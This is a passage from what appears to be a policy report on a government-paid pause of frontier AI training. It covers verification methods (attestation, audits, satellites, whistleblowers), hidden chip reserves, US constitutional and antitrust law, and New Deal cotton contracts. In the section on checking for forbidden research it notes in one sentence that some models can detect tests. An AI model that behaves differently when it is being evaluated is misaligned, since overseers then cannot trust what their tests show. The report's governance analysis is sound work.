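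Electricity would be a minor cost. Running all 100,000 chips at full load for a quarter would use about 240,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $12 million at $50 a megawatt-hour. Still, it is simpler to unplug a chip that has no customers.

### Signed reports from the chip

Some chips can produce a signed record of the software they are running, a process called attestation. As the chip starts up, it calculates a hash of each program it loads and signs the list with its private key. The verifier compares the hashes with those of approved programs. The company does not have to reveal its models or its customers' data, but someone trusted must first confirm that the approved software cannot train a model.

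Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, which cloud companies use to protect customers' data. Baker and colleagues say it could eventually provide the most precise check, but it has the most serious security problems. The report comes from the chip that the verifier distrusts. Someone could extract the key, or a manufacturer could have built in a hidden weakness, and Cankaya notes that there is no accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no such weakness. Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips might have to be replaced, which would take years.

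Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest chips that work only with a valid licence or stop after a set amount of computation, though they acknowledge that many such hardware changes are not ready. These chips would prevent violations rather than just detect them, but they would also let whoever issues the licences shut down a company's or a country's AI services. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of this power.

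### Auditors inside the company

Auditors can begin with records that companies already keep. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that a developer log every job with its user, chip type, time and data. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that could make models more capable and those that could not. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the report.

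In their example of such a report, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent goes to customers and 7 percent is idle. The idle chips include spares, machines that are down and new racks not yet in use. A developer with 100,000 chips and the same idle share could offer 7,000 of them as its contribution to a paid pause without changing anything, so the government should subtract the number of chips that are normally idle from the number it pays for.

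Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could show that a company has moved most of its chips from research to customers, but they could not rule out a single forbidden run. At the example site, 6 percent is 6,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than five days.

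Auditors can also gather evidence by talking to employees and reading company records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors work beside employees and can read the company's messages, code and computing logs but not change them. A big training run involves many people, so it would be hard to keep out of all these records. Inspectors could also judge a project's purpose, which an electricity meter cannot show.

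The method needs no new technology, but it exposes nearly all of a company's trade secrets. The essay argues that rival states can steal most of them anyway. That may be true of some secrets, but a company will still object to handing over the rest, and its competitors would want to hire the inspectors afterwards. Inspectors who spend years in one company may also become as lenient as the county staff in Arkansas who approved rice that did not exist.

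### What the easy check costs

Shutting off all the chips avoids most of these difficulties. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every less extreme restriction requires audited reports on compute use. David (in Somerville) (2026) similarly concludes in a December post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

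The earlier one-quarter example, which idled only the compute that did not serve Anthropic's customers, gives a rough idea of what closure would cost. Switching off the rest would add $2.2 billion. The company would also lose all its sales, which were $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If half of that is left after the costs of those sales, the forgone profit is another $8.5 billion. Closure is easier to check, but it would add almost $11 billion to the bill for one company and one quarter, without counting the harm to customers who depend on the service.

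By comparison, Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of what the monitored hardware costs. A tenth of Anthropic's assumed compute bill would be $0.8 billion a quarter. So even very expensive monitoring would be worth buying if it worked well enough to let the service keep running.

One compromise is to let chips serve customers but restrict their connections. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text but is too slow for the huge sets of numbers that chips exchange during a large training run. Suppose a group sends out 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at 4 bytes each. At that speed, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, would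 take 58 days, and training requires thousands of updates. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but not any code.

A real link would have to be faster, since customers also send long documents and images. Developers are getting better at training with less communication between chips. The restriction does not prevent training within a group, although 128 chips alone would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP. It therefore works well against one very large run but poorly against small experiments. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build the restriction with minor changes to existing technology.

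Even perfect proof that chips are only running finished models would not rule out forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if a model is capable of such research, inspectors must also make sure that nobody is using it for that. They would then have to look at what people ask the model to do, which brings back the privacy problem.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into checking that chips only serve customers. The alternative is to verify training itself, for example by confirming that a run stays below a limit. This is harder, but it would let some training continue. For a short paid pause, inference-only verification seems the better place to start, because the contract can forbid training entirely.

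### A government's own companies and a rival's

A government inspecting its own companies can demand records, question employees under oath and prosecute anyone who lies. A company might mislabel some research, but it is much less likely to rebuild its chips or break into a sealed room. The AI Futures Project thinks government-backed auditors with extensive access should be enough. It thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might work on their own if the penalties were sufficiently harsh.

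When a developer rents chips, the cloud company keeps its own records of their use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies calculate how much compute each customer used and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls chip exports, or to accredited auditors. To hide a run on rented chips, a developer would need the cloud company to falsify its bills and logs too. Cloud companies would have to share information with one another, since a customer could otherwise divide its work among several of them. Two reports a year are far too few for a three-month pause, but the government could ask for weekly reports.

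Checks between rival states are harder because a government may help its companies cheat. It could tamper with equipment before delivery, practise in secret on copies of the inspectors' devices and order employees to lie. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government works with all its companies and wants to use the inspections to steal the other side's models. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, network recorders, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. The human layers could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

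AI Frontiers is more optimistic and compares its proposal to the inspections in which Americans and Russians visited each other's bases and counted warheads. Unlike a warhead, however, a chip can change tasks between visits, so inspectors would depend heavily on computer logs that the other side keeps. Inspectors inside a foreign company would certainly make cheating harder. But unless they could also disconnect most of the chips, they probably wouldn't make a government confident enough to risk its security on the other side not carrying out even one forbidden training run.

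An agreement between rivals could therefore begin with most chips switched off and return them to customers in stages. Similarly, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and better devices would later allow more uses with fewer inspections. Each side would want evidence that a device works before letting the other reconnect thousands of chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for an independent team that would try to defeat the proposed methods and publish the results, including the failures. Governments could pay for that work now, before agreeing on any pause.

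## Finding undeclared chips and restricted research

A developer could pass every inspection of its declared chips and still break a pause. It could train a model on chips it never reported, or its researchers could improve their algorithms with so little computing that nobody outside the company would notice.

Farmers could not easily hide extra planting, because neighbours could see it from the road and aircraft could photograph it. Chips take up much less room. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a building for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cover about 2,000 square metres, or half an acre. At the chip speed assumed earlier, which is close to an H100's, those chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

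### Records from factories and sellers

Chips that have not yet been made are the easiest to track, because so few companies can produce them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could start with a handful of factories, far fewer than the gins that officials watched to enforce the cotton tax. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

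Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the sites in its catalogue of large data centres hold only 15 percent of all the chips. Further work could probably identify most of the other owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how much investigators miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and prosecutors had uncovered about a quarter of it, but allows for 10 to 80 percent.

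Records work best when many chips go missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar gap in customs data for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Neither discrepancy shows where the chips are now, and two countries' customs records can disagree for innocent reasons. Small sales are much harder to catch. One order of 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an Nvidia inspection, but many Chinese sellers dealt in a few dozen chips a month.

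No one appears to have published an estimate of how long it would take to detect a hidden site. The smuggling cases suggest months or years. Epoch AI published its customs comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the period it covers ended. Epoch also notes a long gap between an official hold on shipments to one suspected buyer and the indictment that followed. An agency with current customs data could work faster, but 1,000 hidden chips could break the draft treaty's limit within a month.

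### Satellites, cooling and electricity

The most visible sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days |
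| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | More than 9 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate for satellites mainly on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is a single study with only four small sites, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

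Electricity records are also better at revealing large sites than small ones. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check them all. But millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site of 100 chips. To get the records, inspectors would need the utility's help or, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests, spies with access to grid data.

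These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put its chips inside an existing factory and run them on electricity from the factory's own power plant. Infrared cameras might still detect the heat, and Wasil and colleagues consider them a promising way to find concealed sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

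### Insiders and intelligence agencies

An employee can report a site that satellites would miss. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. The model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer foreign whistleblowers asylum for themselves and their families.

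The government could fund rewards for informants from the payments it withholds from developers that cheat. In the earlier one-quarter example, 1 percent of Anthropic's payment would be $208 million. A reward that large might tempt someone to invent or arrange a violation, so the government should pay only after inspectors confirm the violation and establish that the informant did not cause it.

Whistleblowers are less likely to expose a small site, because a few loyal engineers could run a container of 100 chips. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, follow payments and recruit informants. They don't need the other side's consent, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties would find their work hard to check. A government might know about a hidden site but be unable to prove it exists without exposing its source.

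Inspectors could settle such a dispute by visiting the site at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to demand such visits, and the country concerned is not allowed to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement would need inspections that governments are willing to request over an ordinary suspicion.

### Chips rented in another country

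A satellite survey of China could find every data centre in the country and still miss much of the computing that Chinese companies use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that in December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so Tencent gained access to the equivalent of roughly 37,500 H100s without importing any chips.

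This was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that export controls did not cover computing power sold over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it could not legally buy.

In November 2026 the bureau changed the rule, saying it wanted to prevent companies from getting around export controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or certain other countries. Data centres already providing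 such a service had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days. The rule adds together data centres that work as one system, but a customer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies.

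Customers can also hide behind intermediaries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba. An inspector at that data centre would have found the chips but might not have learned who was using them.

Some developers seem to depend heavily on rented computing. People familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told The Business Times that the company normally releases a major model every six months, and that losing all its overseas computing could stretch this to a year or more.

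The problem extends beyond China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and most of them rent some of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use rented chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. The November rule would not stop a paused American developer from renting chips in Brazil or Japan. A pause contract would have to forbid such rentals, and cloud companies would have to tell inspectors who ultimately controls each large customer.

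### Twenty-eight ways to check for forbidden research

Even a complete count of chips would not stop research. Barnett estimates that eight H100s were enough to develop half of the innovations he studied, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight.

Scher's June 2026 analysis covers how governments could enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research, but does not specify which kinds. It sorts 28 mechanisms into four groups by what they target, and ranks each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

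| Target | Number | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations likely to do forbidden research | 12 | Review of their code by AI | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data secret |

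Scher names some methods that governments could easily start using: whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees. Perhaps five employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that their organisation was doing no forbidden research. This would not stop a competent cheat, but the cheat would have to find several people willing to lie.

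Most ways of checking chips still need substantial development. Inspectors cannot yet prove what data a developer used to train a model, or that a model is incapable of AI research. AI systems can already review code for bugs, but a developer might trick the reviewer or withhold the code that matters. Inspectors could also test models for improvements that the permitted computing does not explain, much as an unusually high yield might make a farm inspector suspect extra fertiliser. But some models can detect tests, so Scher would treat a surprising result only as a reason to investigate.

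Reviewing training runs can catch research that inspectors never saw. A covert group can test ideas on a few hidden chips, but it will probably want a large cluster to make full use of those ideas, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors would compare the code for each training run on those clusters with the methods already known when the ban began. An unfamiliar method could expose the secret research behind it. The check fails if the group has enough hidden chips for the large run too.

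Scher warns that some of the 28 mechanisms may prove undesirable but does not say which. Polygraphs are probably among the weakest, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening employees. Monitoring software on researchers' devices and government review before publication would work better but also be much easier to abuse.

A legal ban could reduce even research that inspectors do not detect, because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. This drop would be less reassuring once AI systems could do most of the research themselves, because a covert project would then need chips but very few people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem.

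### The objection from free inquiry

A ban on research is more intrusive than a limit on chips because inspectors have to look for ideas. They would read researchers' messages, question them about their work and perhaps decide what they could publish. An important algorithm may be a small piece of knowledge, so a government could justify searching almost any notebook or computer. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A vague ban would increase the danger because cautious researchers would also avoid legal work.

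Supporters of research limits reply that the checks could be narrow. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. Automated tools could examine their code and pass only suspected violations to a human, and an international judge could approve searches. Such limits have precedents in American law, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, and in the review boards that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the risk is greater without it.

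The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks because very few people outside weapons laboratories needed to know how to design a bomb, while machine learning is an ordinary university subject with many harmless uses. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would leave most academic work alone. But that would also exclude much of the small-scale research that Barnett identified, so governments would miss some of the useful ideas that come from it.

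A contract for a short paid pause should probably ignore researchers outside the companies that sign it. It could restrict research inside those companies and leave universities free. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, the computing needed for a given model would fall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 in three months, even if the pause did not slow research at all. Over three years, the factor would be at least 27, and a chip limit without any research limit would lose most of its effect. Because a long pause would need research limits, the civil-liberties objection to them is a strong reason to prefer short pauses.

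### How large a hidden reserve would defeat a pause

The size of the reserve depends mostly on how much computing a decisive model needs and how long the pause lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could finish a run of each size in time.

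| Size of the secret run | H100s needed in 90 days | H100s needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 79,000 |

Nobody could reliably find 320 hidden H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three months. Such a run would break the draft treaty but wouldn't necessarily defeat the pause, because models trained with more compute, such as DeepSeek-R1, are already public. A cheat would have to train a model considerably better than those its rivals still have. If that takes 10^26 FLOP, the cheat would need about 32,000 H100s during a three-month pause, which a determined government might be able to hide. In a year-long pause, it would need only 7,900, too few for satellites to detect reliably even if nobody concealed them.

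A three-month training run of 10^27 FLOP would draw some 320 megawatts, so a single site would be very hard to hide. A cheating developer could divide the chips among 320 sites of 1,000 chips each, if it could train one model across all of them. Each site would be less conspicuous, but inspectors would have more sites to find. If each site had only a 1 percent chance of discovery, and the chances were independent, inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

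All these figures assume that the cheat trains a new model from scratch with today's methods. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed. Stealing a rival's model and improving it would also reduce the number, because further training usually takes much less computing than the original run. The draft treaty sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for such training, which 32 chips could reach in 90 days. If a run of that size could turn an existing model into a decisive one, no available method of finding chips would protect the pause.

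An American developer would struggle to hide tens of thousands of chips from its suppliers, its staff and the tax authorities. A foreign government is the greater concern, and China may already have enough undeclared chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into the country. If China gathered them together, they could complete such a run in about 44 days. Most are probably scattered among companies that bought them for ordinary business. A deal with China should therefore begin with an amnesty for owners who declare smuggled chips, since the threat of punishment would give them a reason to keep the chips hidden.

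## Whether the bargain is voluntary, lawful and fair to outsiders

A lawsuit ended the first acreage-reduction contracts. The receivers for the Hoosac Mills Corporation, a cotton manufacturer, refused to pay the processing tax that financed the farm payments. In *United States v. Butler* (1936), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in their favor and held the whole plan unconstitutional.

### The reasoning in *Butler*

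Justice Owen Roberts wrote for the majority. His argument had five steps:

1. The processing tax was not really a tax. A tax supports the government, but this one took money from processors and gave it to farmers. It began and ended with the payments for each crop, and all the revenue went to crop control. The receivers could therefore challenge the whole plan, not just their own bill.
2. Congress may spend money on the general welfare, even on subjects it has no other power to regulate.
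3. The Constitution gives Congress no power over farm production, so that power belongs to the states. The government's lawyers did not try to justify the Act under the power to regulate interstate commerce.
4. The contracts were not voluntary. A farmer who refused would lose the payments, and neighbours who received them could undersell him, perhaps until he was ruined.
5. Even a truly voluntary contract would be invalid, because Congress cannot buy obedience that it has no power to command.

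Roberts warned, for example, that if the country were making too many shoes, Congress could pay each manufacturer to cut output and raise the money by taxing shoe shops or their customers. The same arrangement for AI developers would be a paid pause funded by a tax on AI services.

The claim that farmers could not refuse had weak factual support. Roberts wrote that a farmer who stayed out would receive less for his crops, but the acreage cuts raised the price of cotton for everyone. Justice Harlan Stone, dissenting with Justices Brandeis and Cardozo, pointed out that a third of the 1.5 million cotton farms stayed out in 1934, and 13 percent in 1935. Those that stayed out in 1934 had only 14 percent of the cotton land, or about 13 acres each, compared with 39 for those that took part. Small farmers, who were probably among the neediest, were therefore more likely to refuse, though they also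 had less rent to gain.

"Threat of loss, not hope of gain, is the essence of economic coercion," Stone wrote. He also rejected the idea that Congress may not pay for what it cannot command. If that were so, he argued, the government could give farmers seed but not require them to plant it, and could spend money fighting the boll weevil, a cotton pest, but not pay growers in infected areas to stop planting cotton. Levy (1986), in *Butler, United States v. 297 U.S. 1 (1936)*, calls Stone's dissent one of the most famous in the Court's history and says the ruling helped provoke the constitutional crisis of 1937.

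### What Congress could do by 1942

The Court began to retreat the following year in *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937). An Alabama employer challenged the federal unemployment tax, which gave employers a credit of up to 90 percent if their state had its own unemployment insurance law. The company argued that the credit coerced the states. Cardozo, now writing for the majority, replied that treating temptation as coercion would "plunge the law in endless difficulties".

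He distinguished *Butler* without overruling it, on the grounds that the unemployment tax was not earmarked for a special group, the state had consented, it could withdraw whenever it liked, and relieving unemployment was a lawful federal aim. A farm-style contract with an AI developer could easily lack the first three. Its best defence would be that Congress may lawfully limit AI development, and two later farm cases make that defence strong.

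The Supreme Court's *Mulford v. Smith* (1939) concerned tobacco growers in Georgia and Florida who had sold more than their quotas under the 1938 farm act. The warehouse deducted a penalty of half the market price of the excess. In an opinion by Justice Roberts, who had also written *Butler*, the Court upheld the quotas because they limited sales rather than production. A farmer could still grow as much tobacco as he wanted and store the surplus, though these growers had no storage facilities.

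Three years later, in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court abandoned the distinction between sales and production and allowed Congress to penalise even wheat that never left the farm. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had an allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat but sowed 23. He owed a penalty of $117.11 on the 239 extra bushels, although he usually fed part of his crop to his own animals. Filburn's own wheat had little effect on the national price, but farmers who grew wheat for their own use bought less, and together they did affect it. The Court also saw nothing unfair in regulating farmers whom the government subsidised. Those who cooperated received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents.

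A developer that trains a model only for its own staff is much like Filburn feeding wheat to his cows, because the model replaces services the company might have bought and helps it build products to sell. Congress could therefore probably limit training and internal use as well as releases. If Congress can order a pause, the argument that it may not buy one fails, because that argument depends on Congress lacking the power to order it. A federal contract could rest on both the commerce power and the power to spend for the general welfare, which *Butler* itself interpreted broadly. Congress would still have to appropriate the money and authorise an agency to sign.

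### Buying a pause from a willing developer

An offer of $20 billion for a quarter's pause is not coercive by Stone's test, because a developer that refuses is no worse off than before. It would be coercive if officials hinted that a developer that refused would lose its government contracts or export licences. Courts still take such pressure seriously in some settings. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by threatening to withdraw the money they already received for it.

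The government also has limited power to make people give up constitutional rights in return for a benefit. A promise to switch off chips probably raises no such problem, but a promise not to publish research might, because the First Amendment protects speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two compulsory measures, licences for AI models and secrecy rules for AI research, and concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and model outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation. A short contract that covers only chips would avoid most of this dispute.

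Stone could show that the cotton contracts were voluntary by counting the farmers who had turned them down. The harder problem with a pause is practical, because it may fail if even one large developer refuses. Officials would therefore be tempted to increase the pressure until no developer dared refuse. If they did, an openly compulsory limit would be more honest and easier for a developer to challenge in court.

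### Ordering a pause and paying compensation

In March 2024, a year after an open letter called for a six-month pause, AEI's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* argued that the debate had largely ignored what legal framework could support a pause. If Congress ordered one, developers would probably invoke the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

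Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains how courts decide whether a regulation is a taking. A regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of property can automatically count as one. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner has lost, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and whether it resembles an ordinary seizure.

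The tests Musser applies to laws that force companies to disclose secrets also suggest that a developer would have a weak claim against a three-month ban on training. Its chips could still serve customers, and it could resume training afterwards. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Anthropic's loss of $20.8 billion in the earlier one-quarter example is about 1.5 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation it is seeking. The company could argue that it bought its chips expecting to train on them, but the government could reply that Anthropic's own chief executive had called for limits on the pace. A developer would have a better claim if the government closed its data centres for years.

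Congress could probably order a short pause without paying for it, so compensation would be a political choice. If it did have to pay for a compulsory pause, courts would generally award the market value of what the owner lost, not what the public would pay to avoid a disaster, so the last developer to hold out could no longer demand an enormous sum.

Trade secrets need more care. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that they count as property, and AI companies depend on them because copyright and patents protect little of what they make. xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that general descriptions threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies must publish their safety research would reveal much more than those descriptions.

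Musser advises legislators to provide a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration. When Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies disclose their formulas, a federal appeals court struck down the whole law because it offered no compensation. If the statute included a claims procedure, a developer that proved its case would receive compensation, and the pause would probably continue.

### Agreeing on a pause without the government

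Developers could also agree among themselves to pause, without payment or a government order. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why their lawyers might advise against it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally find agreements to limit output illegal, whatever the reasons for them.

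Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as one of them. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to.

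The risk depends on how the pause is designed. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions, all triggered when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table lists them alongside Felstead's assessment.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree with one another to stop | High, because they jointly restrict output |
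| Each developer signs with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| The law requires developers to stop | Largely none |

Felstead also argues that commitments, notices, verification and penalties help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an agreement, even though the same measures make a pause more effective.

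A paid pause would resemble the version with a shared auditor, because each developer would sign separately with the government. If the contracts took effect only once every rival had signed, they would look more like a joint agreement. Congress could remove this doubt with an explicit exemption, as it did for farm marketing agreements in 1933. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop would be the cleanest solution but the least likely to pass soon, and opposes any general exemption for AI companies.

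Federal guidance would help less than legislation because it does not bind the states or private plaintiffs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in 2026 into collaboration between competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in regulatory comments that unclear rules do harm mainly by deterring cooperation. Just Security reports that AI company employees often say the same in private and blame cautious in-house lawyers. Buying a pause requires an appropriation and mandating one requires a statute, so a dependable pause needs Congress either way.

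### The people who worked the cotton land

The cotton contracts also affected people who had not signed them. Much of the South's cotton grew on land that the owner did not farm himself. A sharecropper supplied only his family's labour and usually received half the crop. A managing share tenant owned his mules and tools, ran the farm himself and kept a larger share.

The cotton contracts for 1934 and 1935 paid 3.5 cents a pound as rent for idle land and at least 1 cent more as a "parity payment". On land worked by a sharecropper, the landlord kept all the rent and half the parity payment. Suppose a sharecropping family farms 20 acres that yield 200 pounds each, and the landlord idles 8 of them. Both payments cover the 1,600 pounds given up, and the price of cotton rises from 6.5 to 12 cents a pound. Before costs, the landlord's and the family's incomes would change as follows:

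| | Before the contract | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | $130 | $208 |
| Sharecropper who keeps his place | $130 | $152 |
| Sharecropper whom the landlord evicts | $130 | $0 |

A sharecropper who stayed could gain a little, so the greatest danger was eviction. A landlord with ten sharecropping families now had work for only six. He could also replace all of them with hired hands, keep the entire crop and parity payment, and pay only wages.

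The contract asked landlords to keep their normal number of tenants as far as possible. In early 1935 some of the AAA's lawyers read this as requiring landlords to keep the same families. Chester Davis, who ran the agency, rejected that reading and dismissed several of them. Holley points out in *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* that tenants had little chance of enforcing the promise locally because they had no place on the county committees. *The American Promise*, a history textbook, describes a Black sharecropper who received only $75 a year from the farm programmes and explained that the politicians, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords too.

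Managing tenants had a right to half the rent, but only if the landlord acknowledged them as managers. An AAA study found that 65 percent of landlords had done so for tenants who kept three quarters of the crop, according to *The Weeping Land and Its People*, which cites David Conrad's history of the sharecroppers. Many landlords thought that no tenant should share the rent.

Historians long blamed the AAA for evictions without much statistical evidence. Volanto's study of Texas, *Leaving the Land* (1996), called the agency's role "alleged" and controversial. Depew, Fishback and Rhode tested the claim in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013) and concluded that the cotton programme played a significant role in displacing Black and white sharecroppers and Black managing tenants, even though evicting them violated the contracts. The programme was not the only cause, since cotton prices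 had collapsed before it began and tractors were replacing field workers. But the statistical result fits the landlords' incentives, and it is better evidence of the programme's effect than the wording of the contracts.

The AAA later paid tenants directly. *An American Dilemma* reports that even sharecroppers were receiving some payments by 1935–36, but landlords still kept the accounts and lent their tenants money, so they could take more than their share. Direct payment also gives a landlord another reason to evict a tenant, because he loses part of the subsidy while the tenant stays. A right to a share of the payment therefore does little for a worker unless he also has a right to stay.

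### Outsiders to an AI contract

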